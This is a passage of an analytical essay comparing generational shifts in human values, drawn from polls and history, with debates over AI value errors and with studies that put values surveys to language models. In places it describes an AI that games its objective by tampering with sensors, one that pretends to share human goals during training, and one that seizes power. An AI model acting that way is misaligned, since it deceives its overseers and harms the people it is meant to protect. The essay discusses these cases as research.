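Opinion changed more on laws against discrimination in jobs, housing and public services. Among adults under 30, support fell from 80% to 70% between 2015 and 2025 (0.3 SD), while among those 65 and over it rose from 61% to 74%. Support among young Republicans fell from 74% to 50%. PRRI's question covers gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people together, and politicians argued much more about transgender people in 2025 than in 2015. Some respondents may therefore have been thinking of a different group in 2025, even though the wording stayed the same.

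News reports have exaggerated the change among young men. PinkNews' *Men under 24 returning to homophobic views of past generations, study suggests* (2026) describes Pew data in which 71% of men born in the 2000s supported same-sex marriage, compared with 77% of men born in the 1990s and 73% of those born in the 1980s. Cox, Grace and Shields (2026), in *Have Young Americans Turned Against Gay Rights?*, point out that Gen Z men are about as liberal on gay rights as the oldest Millennials and much more liberal than Generation X or Baby Boomer men. They agree that something has changed, however. The share of Americans who thought the country should do more to ensure equal rights for gay and lesbian people fell from half in 2020 to 39% in 2025. But people who think gay Americans already have equal rights could say the country doesn't need to do more without having become any less tolerant.

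Tests of automatic attitudes also show a small reversal. Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, added data from 2.5 million American volunteers to website data covering 2007 to 2020. They found that automatic bias rose by 9% against gay people and 6% against Black people between 2021 and 2024. The increases look larger as percentages because the starting scores were low. The average anti-gay score fell from 0.31 in 2007 to 0.11 at the start of 2021, then rose to 0.12, an increase of about 0.02 SD.

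Anti-gay bias rose faster among the young. The average score rose from 0.02 to 0.07 among volunteers under 20, an increase of about 0.1 SD, and from 0.26 to 0.27 among those over 40. In earlier years, bias had fallen fastest among the young. They are still much less biased than older people, and the volunteers are not a random sample. But PRRI found a change in the same direction, so a small cohort reversal in American views of gay people is plausible.

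### Do young men want obedient wives?

"Almost a third of Gen Z men agree a wife should obey her husband" was the headline of King's College London's *Almost a third of Gen Z men agree a wife should obey* (2026). The college and the polling firm Ipsos had surveyed 23,268 people in 29 countries. Ipsos' *International Women's Day 2026* (2026) gives the answers by generation, averaged across countries:

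| Men who agree that | Gen Z | Millennials | Generation X | Baby Boomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a wife should always obey her husband | 31% | 29% | 21% | 13% |
| a husband should have the final word on important decisions | 33% | 28% | 23% | 17% |
| women with successful careers are more attractive to men | 41% | 38% | 32% | 27% |
| they define themselves as feminists | 36% | 33% | 29% | 27% |

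The gap between Gen Z and Baby Boomer men on obedience is 0.6 SD. It is just as wide among women (18% of Gen Z women and 6% of Baby Boomer women agreed), so whatever causes it is not limited to young men.

A single survey cannot separate the effects of age from those of cohort. The Gen Z men were between 16 and about 30. Many had never lived with a partner, and some may change their minds when they do. Nobody asked Baby Boomers the same question when they were 20, and many of them might have agreed.

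The mix of countries may also create part of the gap. Agreement that a wife should always obey her husband ranged from 66% in Indonesia to 4% in Sweden, with Malaysia at 60%, India at 52%, the United States at 23% and Britain at 13%. Suppose that 60% of people of every age agree in one country and 10% in another. If the first country supplies 40% of the young respondents but only 15% of the old ones, pooling everyone gives 30% agreement among the young and about 18% among the old, even though neither country has a generation gap. Averaging the gaps within each country would avoid this problem.

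It would not remove the bias from online samples. Ipsos warns that its respondents in countries such as Indonesia, Malaysia and South Africa are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. This bias is probably stronger among older people, because fewer of them are online. A retired teacher in Jakarta who answers internet surveys may be much more liberal than most Indonesians her age, while a 20-year-old who answers them is less unusual.

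In the table, young men were more likely than older men to want obedient wives, but also to call themselves feminists and to say that successful women are attractive. Some may sincerely hold all these views, while others may agree with any statement in a survey, as some young people do in paid online surveys about churchgoing. The mix of countries could also produce this pattern, since India had the highest share of self-described feminists (68%) and one of the highest shares in favour of obedience.

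Repeated questions in the same Ipsos series do not suggest that young men's views are hardening quickly. In an earlier edition covering 31 countries, *Millennials and Gen Z less in favour of gender equality than older*, 60% of Gen Z men thought that efforts to promote women's equality had gone so far that they discriminated against men, compared with 57% in 2026.

Between 2019 and 2026, the share of all adults who think equal rights for women have gone "far enough" in their country rose in 23 of 24 countries. People answering this question, like the one about doing more for gay rights, are judging how much has already changed, so their answers alone cannot show whether they want less equality than before.

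### American trends among young men

GSS questions on gender go back decades, so researchers can compare young men today with young men in the past. Richard Reeves and Allen Downey made this comparison for the American Institute for Boys and Men, a research group, in *No, young men are not turning away from gender equality* (2024). They examined questions about working mothers, about men earning while women keep house, and about whether men are better suited emotionally to politics. Support for equality had generally grown among men under 30, as it had among older men and women.

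Young men became somewhat less willing to support special efforts to hire and promote women, but Reeves and Downey argue that a person can oppose such preferences and still believe in equality. People can also support equality without calling themselves feminists. Reeves and Downey cite a YouGov experiment in which 32% of Americans said they were feminists, while 77% of a comparable group said that men and women should have equal rights and status and be treated equally in every way. The Survey Center on American Life (2023) reports that 43% of Gen Z men call themselves feminists, compared with a majority of Millennial men, but part of this difference may reflect a change in what the label means to young men.

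The main weakness of the GSS evidence is that each survey includes few men under 30, so their results vary a lot from one survey to the next and can suggest a reversal that did not happen. The setbacks that the Council on Contemporary Families reported in 2017 led to newspaper articles about Millennial men who wanted wives at home. In the most striking example, the share of men aged 18 to 25 who rejected the idea of a male earner and a female homemaker fell from 83% in the 1990s to 72% in 2014 (Fortune, 2017). If each survey included about 100 such men, chance could account for the whole drop. Newer data soon pointed towards greater equality. But small samples could also hide a real reversal, and Reeves and Downey wrote before the 2024 GSS results came out.

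A more recent poll supports them. The Argument's *The bros are more liberal than you think* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 3,003 registered voters in which younger men gave more progressive answers than older men to every question about changing gender norms. For example, 52% of men under 45 disagreed that society would benefit from a return to traditional gender roles, compared with 43% of older men. Men under 45 include many Millennials, though, so this comparison could miss a change confined to men in their early twenties.

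Extreme views are rare even in the youngest group. Undem and Gans (2026) surveyed 1,661 Gen Z adults for *Why most young men aren't persuaded by masculinity politics* and found that 25% of the men thought women's gains had come at men's expense, while 5% would take away women's right to vote.

American data give little evidence that younger generations support women's basic rights less than older ones do. The World Values Survey is less reassuring, because the trend toward greater support may be weakening among younger people, but slower growth in support would count as a pause rather than a reversal.

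### Is there a cultural backlash?

In *Cultural Backlash* (2019), Ronald Inglehart and the political scientist Pippa Norris proposed a general explanation for political reactions against liberal change. As younger, more liberal cohorts replace older ones, people with traditional values go from a majority to a minority. Near that tipping point, many of them feel like strangers in their own country and vote for authoritarian populists such as Donald Trump. Because older people vote more often than the young, people with traditional values can still win elections after they become a minority.

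The political scientist Armin Schäfer reanalysed European survey data in *Cultural Backlash? How (Not) to Explain the Rise of Authoritarian Populism* (2022). He found that the generations differed much less in their attitudes than they should if older generations drive the reaction, and that older voters were no more likely than younger ones to support authoritarian populist parties. Both findings are serious problems for the theory. PRRI's figures also fit it badly, because Americans over 65 became much more favourable to same-sex marriage in the decade of Trump's two election victories.

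Norris and Inglehart could reply that their theory does not require anyone's values to change. Traditional people might keep the same views but care more about them when they vote. If so, a populist victory is poor evidence that values have become more traditional. In *Democracy Erodes from the Top* (2023), the political scientist Larry Bartels found that Europeans had not become more hostile to immigrants while populist parties were gaining votes.

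### Reversals imposed by governments

In February 1794, France's revolutionary parliament abolished slavery in the colonies. In 1802, under Napoleon Bonaparte, the legislature voted 211 to 63 to keep it in colonies where abolition had never taken effect. The army then restored it in Guadeloupe, where enslaved people had been freed in 1794. Hundreds of them died fighting the soldiers. France did not abolish slavery again until 1848.

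France's restoration of colonial slavery in 1802, eight years after abolishing it, is the clearest case of a government undoing a great moral reform, but there is little sign that French public opinion reversed in that time. The deputies of 1794 voted for abolition after rebels in Saint-Domingue had forced French officials there to proclaim freedom, and when France needed Black soldiers to fight Britain and Spain. Bonaparte, who restored slavery, wanted the income from sugar. Most French people may never have had a firm view about slavery in the colonies.

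Afghanistan is a modern example with some survey evidence. After the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, they barred girls from secondary schools and later women from universities. In a UN Women survey of more than 2,000 Afghans, published in 2025, 92% said it was important for girls to continue their education. Some people may have given the answer they thought a UN agency wanted, but the result is no evidence that the public has adopted the Taliban's view. If the bans last, they could still change the values of children who grow up under them.

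### Religious revivals

Communist governments closed churches and taught atheism for decades, and religion revived in several countries when they fell. Pew Research Center's *Russians Return to Religion, But Not to Church* (2014) compares surveys from 1991 and 2008:

| Russian adults who | 1991 | 2008 | Latent shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| call themselves Orthodox Christians | 31% | 72% | 1.1 SD |
| believe in God | 38% | 56% | 0.5 SD |
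| attend services at least monthly | 2% | 7% | 0.6 SD |

Russia's return to religious identity took only 17 years and was as large as many of the well-known liberal shifts. Most people who called themselves Orthodox in 2008 still rarely went to church, so for many the label probably had more to do with being Russian than with faith. Others had presumably been believers already and felt free to say so once the state stopped punishing them. Religion did not revive everywhere after communism ended, and in the Czech Republic the share of Catholics fell from 44% in 1991 to 21% in 2015.

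A newer and less certain revival is among young American men. Christian Today's *Young men in the US overtake women on religious commitment* reports Gallup data in which the share of men aged 18 to 29 who call religion very important rose from 28% to 42% in two years, while the share among young women stayed at around 30%. Only about a sixth of this age group is replaced in two years, so men entering it could not have caused the rise alone. Either many young men changed their minds or the samples differed.

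### The generation that grew up under the Nazis

Jews had equal legal rights throughout Germany from 1871. The Nazis took away their citizenship in 1935, banned marriages between Jews and other Germans, and later murdered about six million Jews across Europe. Prejudice against Jews was already widespread before the Nazis took power in 1933, so these laws and crimes alone do not show how much ordinary Germans' values changed.

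*Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (2015), by the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, used surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked Germans about Jews. Among people who had grown up under the Nazi regime, strongly anti-Semitic views were two to three times as common as in the population as a whole. Ageing cannot easily explain this, because people born earlier were less likely to hold such views.

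The Nazi government caused a documented reversal between cohorts by making Germans who grew up under it more anti-Semitic. Voigtländer and Voth attribute this mainly to schools and youth organisations, which were most effective in districts where anti-Semitic parties had already been popular before the First World War. The effect was still measurable more than fifty years after the regime fell, but it did not pass in full to the next generation, as Germans born after the war were much less likely to be strongly anti-Semitic.

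## Is this change large or small beside the value errors feared from AI?

An AI value error is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its makers, or people in general, wanted it to pursue. The writers most worried about such errors fear a very powerful system that lacks a value people have always had, or pursues a goal no human has ever had, rather than one with the opinions of a Victorian landowner or of somebody born in 2150. Their critics reply that human values have already changed greatly and will change much more, with or without AI.

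### Missing values and alien ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argued in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that a future not shaped by values inherited in detail from humans would contain almost nothing of worth. In his examples, an AI has nearly all of our values but lacks one. An AI without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. One that wanted the feelings people enjoy, but did not care whether they were true, might feel that it had made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. An AI that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky was not sure that this was possible. He thought there was more than one value whose loss alone would ruin the future, but he did not think this was true of every value.

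Yudkowsky writes that he would welcome a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures he could not begin to understand. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, he and Nate Soares say that locking civilisation into the values of the 21st century would be "outright dystopian". So they do not object to a good deal of change in values between generations.

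Value fragility is the claim that slightly different values lead to very different outcomes when pursued with great power. The usual argument for it starts with how few options everyday life offers. A restaurant owner who cares only about online ratings will mostly cook well, just like one who cares about her customers' pleasure. If the first owner could do anything at all, her surest way to get perfect ratings would be to fake them, and the food would no longer matter.

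Moral systems that agree about ordinary cases may likewise disagree about extreme ones. *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) quotes an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. Utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, agree with religious believers that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But with unlimited power, the utilitarians might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the believers might have everyone sing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

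In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares expect a larger error than one missing value. Evolution gave people a taste for sweet things because sugar supplied energy, and people then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost none. They expect AI systems to end up with similarly twisted versions of what their makers trained them to do, and so with "strange and alien preferences". In another part of the supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they say it is implausible that an AI would lack only the love of novelty, because engineers skilled enough to get everything else right would almost surely be able to keep it from acting until they had finished.

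Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a few human-like drives would help much. An AI with something like curiosity and a wish to conserve nature might preserve humanity, but only after editing people to suit its other preferences, much as people who want to conserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children. They stress that having some human values is different from having all of them at a low weight. An AI that had all of them might still give people a good future, using a tiny share of the universe's resources.

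Two of the errors feared from AI, a future in which nobody is conscious and one that repeats a single perfect day forever, have no obvious size in standard deviations (SD), which are useful only for subjects on which people differ. Pollsters do not ask about either. SD also cannot measure the distance between the average person and an AI that wanted only paperclips, the standard example of a goal with no human worth.

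### Hanson's reply

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) objects that the argument in Yudkowsky's book about AI proves too much. If nobody can predict what a mind will want after training or natural selection changes it, nobody can predict what our descendants will want either. By the same reasoning, we should expect them to be joyless and to kill anyone weaker than themselves.

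Some people answer that AI will change faster than humans, or that human desires are less pliable than an AI's. Hanson replies that human culture also changes quickly and makes people "quite pliable". He also doubts that happiness is rare among possible minds, that people can learn nothing from training about what a system will want later, and that people will lose all influence over AI systems early on.

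In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases conversations in which Hanson describes how far he thinks values have moved. Hanson says visitors from the ancient world would be troubled that people no longer worship their gods or honour their family lines, that they talk back to their elders, and that they put romance before duty to their families. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz answers that most such visitors would come to approve of the modern world after the first shock. He says he would himself be mostly content with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC. Katja Grace, who researches AI risk, suggests that people have mainly changed their views about means, and that core values such as experiencing happiness have changed little.

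Hanson replies to Grace that the ancients cared much less about happiness, and that nobody can say where the core begins. A man who loves a particular song might not mind if it disappeared, as long as people still enjoyed hip hop. He might not mind hip hop disappearing if they still enjoyed music, or music disappearing if they still enjoyed something equally complex and skilful. Hanson sees no principle for choosing among these levels. The same difficulty arose with Confucius and the stolen sheep, where Mowshowitz and Hanson could agree on every fact about ancient China and still disagree about whether its values were close to ours.

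The surveys only partly support Hanson. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries' values have moved apart. In *World Value Drift*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls this "mildly good news" for the diversity of values, because Asia and Africa have stayed much the same while the rich West has changed. But he suspects that elites everywhere are closer to the Western trend and that other people will eventually follow them.

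If values barely moved in Asia and Africa over forty years, rapid drift is not a general rule of human life, even in a period of great economic change. Yet Hanson's claim is about thousands of years, and small changes could add up. Suppose that the average view on some question moves by 0.3 SD every generation, roughly the pace of a typical American attitude. The table shows how far it would travel, measured in today's SDs:

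| Time | Every step in the same direction | Each step in a random direction (typical distance) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 generation (30 years) | 0.3 SD | 0.3 SD |
| 10 generations (300 years) | 3 SD | 0.9 SD |
| 100 generations (3,000 years) | 30 SD | 3 SD |

If values moved steadily for ten generations, the total change would be about as large as the change in American approval of interracial marriage since 1958. After a hundred generations, the two populations would hardly overlap. Trends in the surveys do reverse, so the last column may be more accurate for many questions. But neither column includes any force that pulls values back, and much of the disagreement is about whether such a force exists.

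### Does biology hold people back?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the governance of AI, wrote in an online discussion that human biology creates at least very strong biases towards certain values, if not hard limits, and that an AI system need not share them. People who worry about future beings with very different and very bad values therefore have reason to worry about AI in particular.

Garfinkel compares AI with the rise of farming, which began more than 10,000 years ago. Farming societies came to accept more inequality and more slavery than the hunter-gatherers before them. He thinks the outcome of AI could be much worse by our standards than farming was by the standards of hunter-gatherers. He thinks farmers' values changed largely because technology and economic life had changed first. His rough guess is that if technology and the economy had not changed, the average society of 1000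 AD would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC.

The moral rules that Curry and colleagues found across societies, and the similar rankings of Schwartz's values, fit Garfinkel's view fairly well. People with the same bodies and the same long childhoods seem to develop broadly similar values, whatever their culture. Shared biology may explain this, but societies without such rules might also have collapsed. In that case, groups of AI systems that had to cooperate might face some of the same pressure.

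Even if biology has so far limited how much values change, it may not always do so. Hanson expects genetic engineering to allow larger changes in people, and no survey or archive can show what people would value after that.

### Carlsmith turns the argument on humans

In a January 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith splits Hanson's case into a claim that AI systems will be more like us than people fear and a claim that future humans will be less like us than people assume. The first depends on companies designing AI systems to fill human jobs, and on laws and markets restraining them as they restrain people. Carlsmith writes that Hanson "misses a lot of the core doom concern" on two points. He thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that a system that fits into the economy will have values like ours. Hanson also assumes that laws against murder and theft would still bind AI systems that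 held most of the real power.

Carlsmith takes the second claim more seriously. He doubts that the ancient Greeks would be as horrified by us, on reflection, as Hanson supposes. Aristotle, for instance, might have accepted a good argument that nobody is a slave by nature. But if human values will drift until our descendants create a world that is worthless to us, people who fear AI because it could create such a world have the same reason to fear their descendants.

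In a second essay, *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith argues that value fragility could make even people alive today a danger to each other. The argument from extreme power includes no threshold for how much two sets of values must differ before they lead to very different outcomes. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a perfect experience repeated forever, or with blissful lives inside a simulation, both futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might each want to fill the universe with something the other finds pointless. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that people should not trust even themselves with the future after reading a book that changes them slightly.

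Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many people, given such power, would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. He suggests that if small differences in values between people would not be ruinous, this may be a clue that small differences between people and AI systems would not be either.

It is hard to dismiss human drift as harmless while treating every AI value error as fatal. If any difference in values ruins the outcome, then the 0.3 SD between one generation and the next is already too much, at least once somebody has enough power. If some differences are tolerable, an AI with errors of human size might be tolerable too. Yudkowsky and Soares can argue that AI errors will be of a different kind from human ones, but they would need evidence about AI systems to support that, beyond the fact that small errors are possible.

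### Are human values a point or a region?

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that the errors in an AI's values might well be no larger than the differences between people's values. People would probably still disagree after thinking for as long as they liked, so "human values" is a region containing many sets of values. Letting an AI with values inside that region decide the long-run future would be no worse, on average, than letting some other human decide it. It then matters how far from the target training leaves an AI's values, and whether that is close enough.

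The surveys give a rough idea of how widely human values vary. An AI whose values differed from its makers' by about 1 SD on a typical question would be about as far from them as a neighbour is. Staying within the human range is a modest standard, because slaveholders and torturers also held human values.

Grace expects errors in training to be small, and compares learning values with learning faces. A face without a nose does not look human, but programs that generate pictures of faces almost never leave the nose out. In her view, leaving boredom out of a list of human values written from memory is like a child forgetting the nose when drawing a face from memory. Writing values down this way may have seemed closer to the plan for AI in 2009. Modern systems instead learn from huge numbers of examples, and more examples usually mean smaller errors. People also learn many of their values from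 examples, so AI systems' errors might be similar in size to people's.

A common reply to Grace is that copying faces is easier than the task people fear, which is searching for whatever scores highest on a learned standard. When researchers ask a program to find the image that a face detector rates as most face-like, the result often doesn't look like a face. An AI that searched for the world that scored highest on its learned idea of human values might go wrong in the same way. Its errors could be tiny in familiar situations but enormous in a rare one. For example, it might come to value reports that people are safe, and discover that tampering with the sensors is easier than protecting anyone. Grace also recognises the danger that a system with quite different goals might only pretend to share ours during training, in which case its values could be arbitrarily far from ours.

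### Why distance and harm can come apart

The size of a difference in values does not determine how much harm it does, as an invented example shows. Suppose we value three goods: pleasure with a weight of 0.3, friendship with 0.3 and knowledge with 0.4. Our successors value the same goods but weight them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They control all the resources and divide them as they like.

Suppose first that returns diminish, so that each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. A standard way to express this is with logarithms:

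our value = 0.3 ln(pleasure) + 0.3 ln(friendship) + 0.4 ln(knowledge)

Here each good stands for the share of resources spent on it. With this formula, people do best by spending in proportion to their weights. We would have put 40% into knowledge, and our successors put in 20%. Our loss is

0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.124

Since e^(−0.124) is about 0.88, their choice is as bad for us as losing 12% of the resources and spending the rest our own way.

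Now suppose that returns are constant, so that the thousandth unit of a good adds as much as the first. Our successors then put everything into pleasure, their favourite. Each unit of pleasure is worth 0.3 to us, but each unit of knowledge would have been worth 0.4, so we lose 25% of the value we could have had. The table adds three more extreme successors:

| Successors' weights for pleasure, friendship and knowledge | Our loss if returns diminish | Our loss if returns are constant |
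|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 12% | 25% |
| 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 | 69% | 25% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | no limit | 25% |
| none (they want something else) | no limit | 100% |

If returns diminish, reducing the weight of knowledge from 0.01 to zero is a very small change in values, but it turns a 69% loss into one that no amount of pleasure and friendship can make up. If returns are constant, the same change adds no further loss, because successors in both rows spend nothing on knowledge. If our successors pursue something entirely outside our list, we lose everything on either assumption.

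The logarithm probably exaggerates the third case, because a world of happy friends who know nothing would be worth something to most people. But many think the parts of a good life depend on each other, so a great deal of one cannot replace another.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) explores a similar model, in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. If each of five factors takes a random value between 0 and 1, their expected average is 0.5 but their expected product is only about 0.03. One factor near zero brings the product close to zero even if the other four are perfect. The essay applies this to futures run by humans as well as by AI. People might, for example, build a rich and peaceful society but treat enormous numbers of conscious digital beings as property.

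Under constant returns, the loss can also exceed the 25% in the table. It depends on how much we value the one thing our successors want most. Suppose they want a form of happiness slightly different from ours, and we consider it a tenth as good. They will turn everything into that form, and we will lose 90%. Carlsmith's two utilitarians are in this position.

The example also assumes that the successors control everything. Suppose instead that they control half the resources and give knowledge no weight, that returns diminish, and that a good counts for us whoever provides it. They put 25% of all resources into pleasure and 25% into friendship. We can add 5% to each and spend the remaining 40% on knowledge. All the resources are then divided exactly as we would have chosen, so we lose nothing, whereas our loss was unlimited when the successors controlled everything. If they wanted paperclips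 instead, we would lose half the resources but could still live well on the rest.

### What each side assumes

Yudkowsky and Soares assume an AI system that falls in one of the last two rows of the table, usually the last, and is strong enough to take control of everything. Grace thinks AI could realistically fall in the first row. Hanson thinks AI systems will inherit much of our outlook, which also puts them near the first row in the short run. But he expects human descendants to drift a very long way over time. He also expects power to remain spread among many competing groups, in which case even a large error in one system might do limited damage.

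In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that a powerful system pursuing long-term goals as hard as it could would ruin the future unless those goals were exactly right. But he thinks people can avoid building such a system. An AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power could be safe even if its motives were rather strange, just as a program can recognise cats reliably without seeing them as people do. He still considers it extremely dangerous to depend on this with systems more intelligent than humans.

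In surveys and historical records, even the well-known shifts of about one standard deviation in a generation were mostly changes in how people rank familiar values or whom they apply them to. No known society has stopped valuing conscious experience or come to want something like paperclips. It is therefore hard to support the claim that human values have already changed as much as an AI's might. The evidence does not rule out such a change over thousands of years or after people alter their own biology.

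Slavery is a historical case close to the third row of the table. Many slaveholders praised freedom, kindness and loyalty, as abolitionists did, but gave almost no weight to the freedom of the people they owned. The enslaved lost nearly everything that mattered to them, because their owners had almost complete power over them. So people whose values are well within the human range can do enormous harm when they exclude someone from their moral concern and face little resistance.

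No past generation had the power to remake the world exactly as it wished. Parents and children lived alongside each other, rivals held some of the resources, and nature limited what anyone could do. History therefore cannot show what would happen if someone pursued even ordinary human values without these checks. It also cannot show how large the errors in an AI's values will be, because those depend on how its makers train it and can only be estimated by studying AI systems.

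## How far are AI models' measured values from those of living and past generations?

The most direct way to compare an AI system's values with people's is to give both the same questionnaire. Researchers have done this since 2023 with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models first learn to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and their makers then train them further to give answers that people rate highly. Either stage could affect how a model answers a question such as whether divorce is ever justifiable.

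### The first surveys of language models

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues put American opinion-poll questions to several models. The models' answers were closest to those of left-leaning, educated and well-off people. The same year, Esin Durmus and colleagues extended the comparison to other countries, using questions from Pew and the World Values Survey.

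In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues used ten survey questions to place five of OpenAI's GPT models on Inglehart and Welzel's map of countries' values. One axis runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put physical and economic security first, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and personal choice. The models' answers placed them near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

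In *The Generation Gap*, Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024) compared six models with six age groups in 62 countries. They put each World Values Survey question to the models in eight formats, averaged the answers, and measured the distance between each model and each age group on 13 subjects, from religion to security. In the United States the models were generally closest to the young. The pattern was weaker in Ethiopia and Nigeria, and some of the models' answers lay outside the range of every age group. The researchers suspect that training on human ratings pushes models towards extreme answers, such as those of a committed atheist.

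### Where newer models fall among countries

All those models are now obsolete, but newer ones lean the same way. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, gave 144 WVS questions to GPT-5, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and several others. Each model stated what percentage of people would choose each answer, and the researchers compared these percentages with real ones from 66 countries. Their score depends on how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set of percentages into the other:

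score = 1 − (average move ÷ longest possible move)

If half the people in a country would have to change their answers by one step on a four-point scale to match a model's, the average change is 0.5 of a possible 3 steps, and the model scores 0.83. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for the United States, 0.82 for China and 0.79 for Egypt. If people's answers typically have a standard deviation (SD) of 0.3 on a scale of length 1, the average gap is at most about 0.3 SD for Americans and 0.7 SD for Egyptians. The American gap is similar to one generation's change on a typical American attitude question. However, the models were told to estimate how humans would respond, so the scores do not measure the models' own answers.

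In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models to choose the answers closest to their own views on 101 World Values Survey questions. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the largest possible difference), the average gap between the models' answers and the public's ranged from 0.31 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.37 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

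Those gaps look large partly because no single answer can match a population that disagrees. Suppose a country's people divide evenly among the four points of a scale. The best single answer is then 0.33 away from the public, and a randomly chosen citizen's answer is 0.42 away on average. The models may therefore be no further from a national public than many of its own members are.

The size of the gap also depends on how the researcher frames the question:

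| Average gap from the matching public | Question in the local language, no country named | User says which country they are from | Model plays a person from that country | Model predicts that person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

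Naming a country helped most on religion. It helped much less on trust in institutions and on democracy, where the models' answers often moved in the wrong direction.

Users seldom ask a chatbot for its opinion on divorce, but its values can also show in the everyday help it gives. A reply to someone grieving, for instance, can appeal to faith or leave it out. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 such requests for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India which of several replies they preferred, and had 21 models write their own replies. Another model then labelled the values each reply favoured, and its labels matched the researchers' own 80% to 91% of the time.

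People in every country spread across all four corners of the cultural map. The English replies of all 21 models fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expression corner, which contained only 41% of people's scores. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional replies in Hindi. When the researchers asked for four replies that represented diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%.

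A model's exact position on the map is much less certain than its general direction. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put Tao and colleagues' ten questions to 12 models, most of them small or fairly old, in 30 wordings. The ten models they could place, including those from Chinese companies, were all on the self-expression side. But changing the tone of the instructions could move a model by up to 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries.

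For 42% of model-question pairs, the variation from wording and chance was larger than the spread between models. That figure partly reflects how similar the models are, since even a little noise can exceed a small difference. Refusals were a separate problem; Llama 3.1, for example, never answered the questions on homosexuality and abortion.

### One answer on the scale of generations

GPT-4o and three smaller models always gave the highest answer, 10 ("always justifiable"), to all 30 wordings of the WVS question on homosexuality. People around the world in the 1990s gave an average answer of 3.1 (SD 3.0), according to VoxDash's *Justifiable*, so the four models were 2.3 SD above the average person. They were still within the human range, since 7.5% of people also answered 10.

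British acceptance of homosexuality rose by 1.6 SD between 1981 and 2022, according to figures from King's College London. The lowest answer that counted as "justifiable" was 1.2 SD above the British average in 1981 but 0.4 SD below it in 2022. Someone who answered 10 would have been in a small minority in 1981 and in the majority in 2022. These figures compare survey years, not birth cohorts. But later cohorts in rich democracies are generally more accepting, so the four models are probably closer to today's young adults than to those adults' grandparents at any age.

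Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent. Its answer changed in 25 of 29 rewordings, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, or about 0.4 of the human standard deviation. Rewording the question moved its answer about as far as a typical American attitude moves in thirty years.

### Do models know how much values have changed?

Models can also describe other people's values, including those of people in the past. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four recent models (GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash) how the people of 40 countries would answer ten WVS questions. They compared the estimates with surveys from about 1999 to 2023.

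When the researchers named only the country, the models' estimates were 0.15 to 0.24 units from that country's latest survey result. By comparison, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map. The units are standard deviations of individual answers, averaged across questions. When the researchers named no country, the distance rose to between 0.49 and 0.62 units, so the models' estimates for an unspecified population do not match the world average.

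The models were worse at describing change. Their descriptions of a country matched a survey taken on average 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one. In ten countries where values had moved steadily in one direction, the models reproduced only 45% to 68% of the movement, even when told the year. Six other countries had reversed course, and the four models reproduced the reversal in four of 24 cases. Someone relying on these models would probably underestimate how far values had moved between generations.

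### Choices between lives

Most survey questions do not force anyone to trade one good against another. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, inferred such trade-offs from models' choices between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives in different countries. For each kind of outcome, they fitted a curve:

utility = a ln(N) + b

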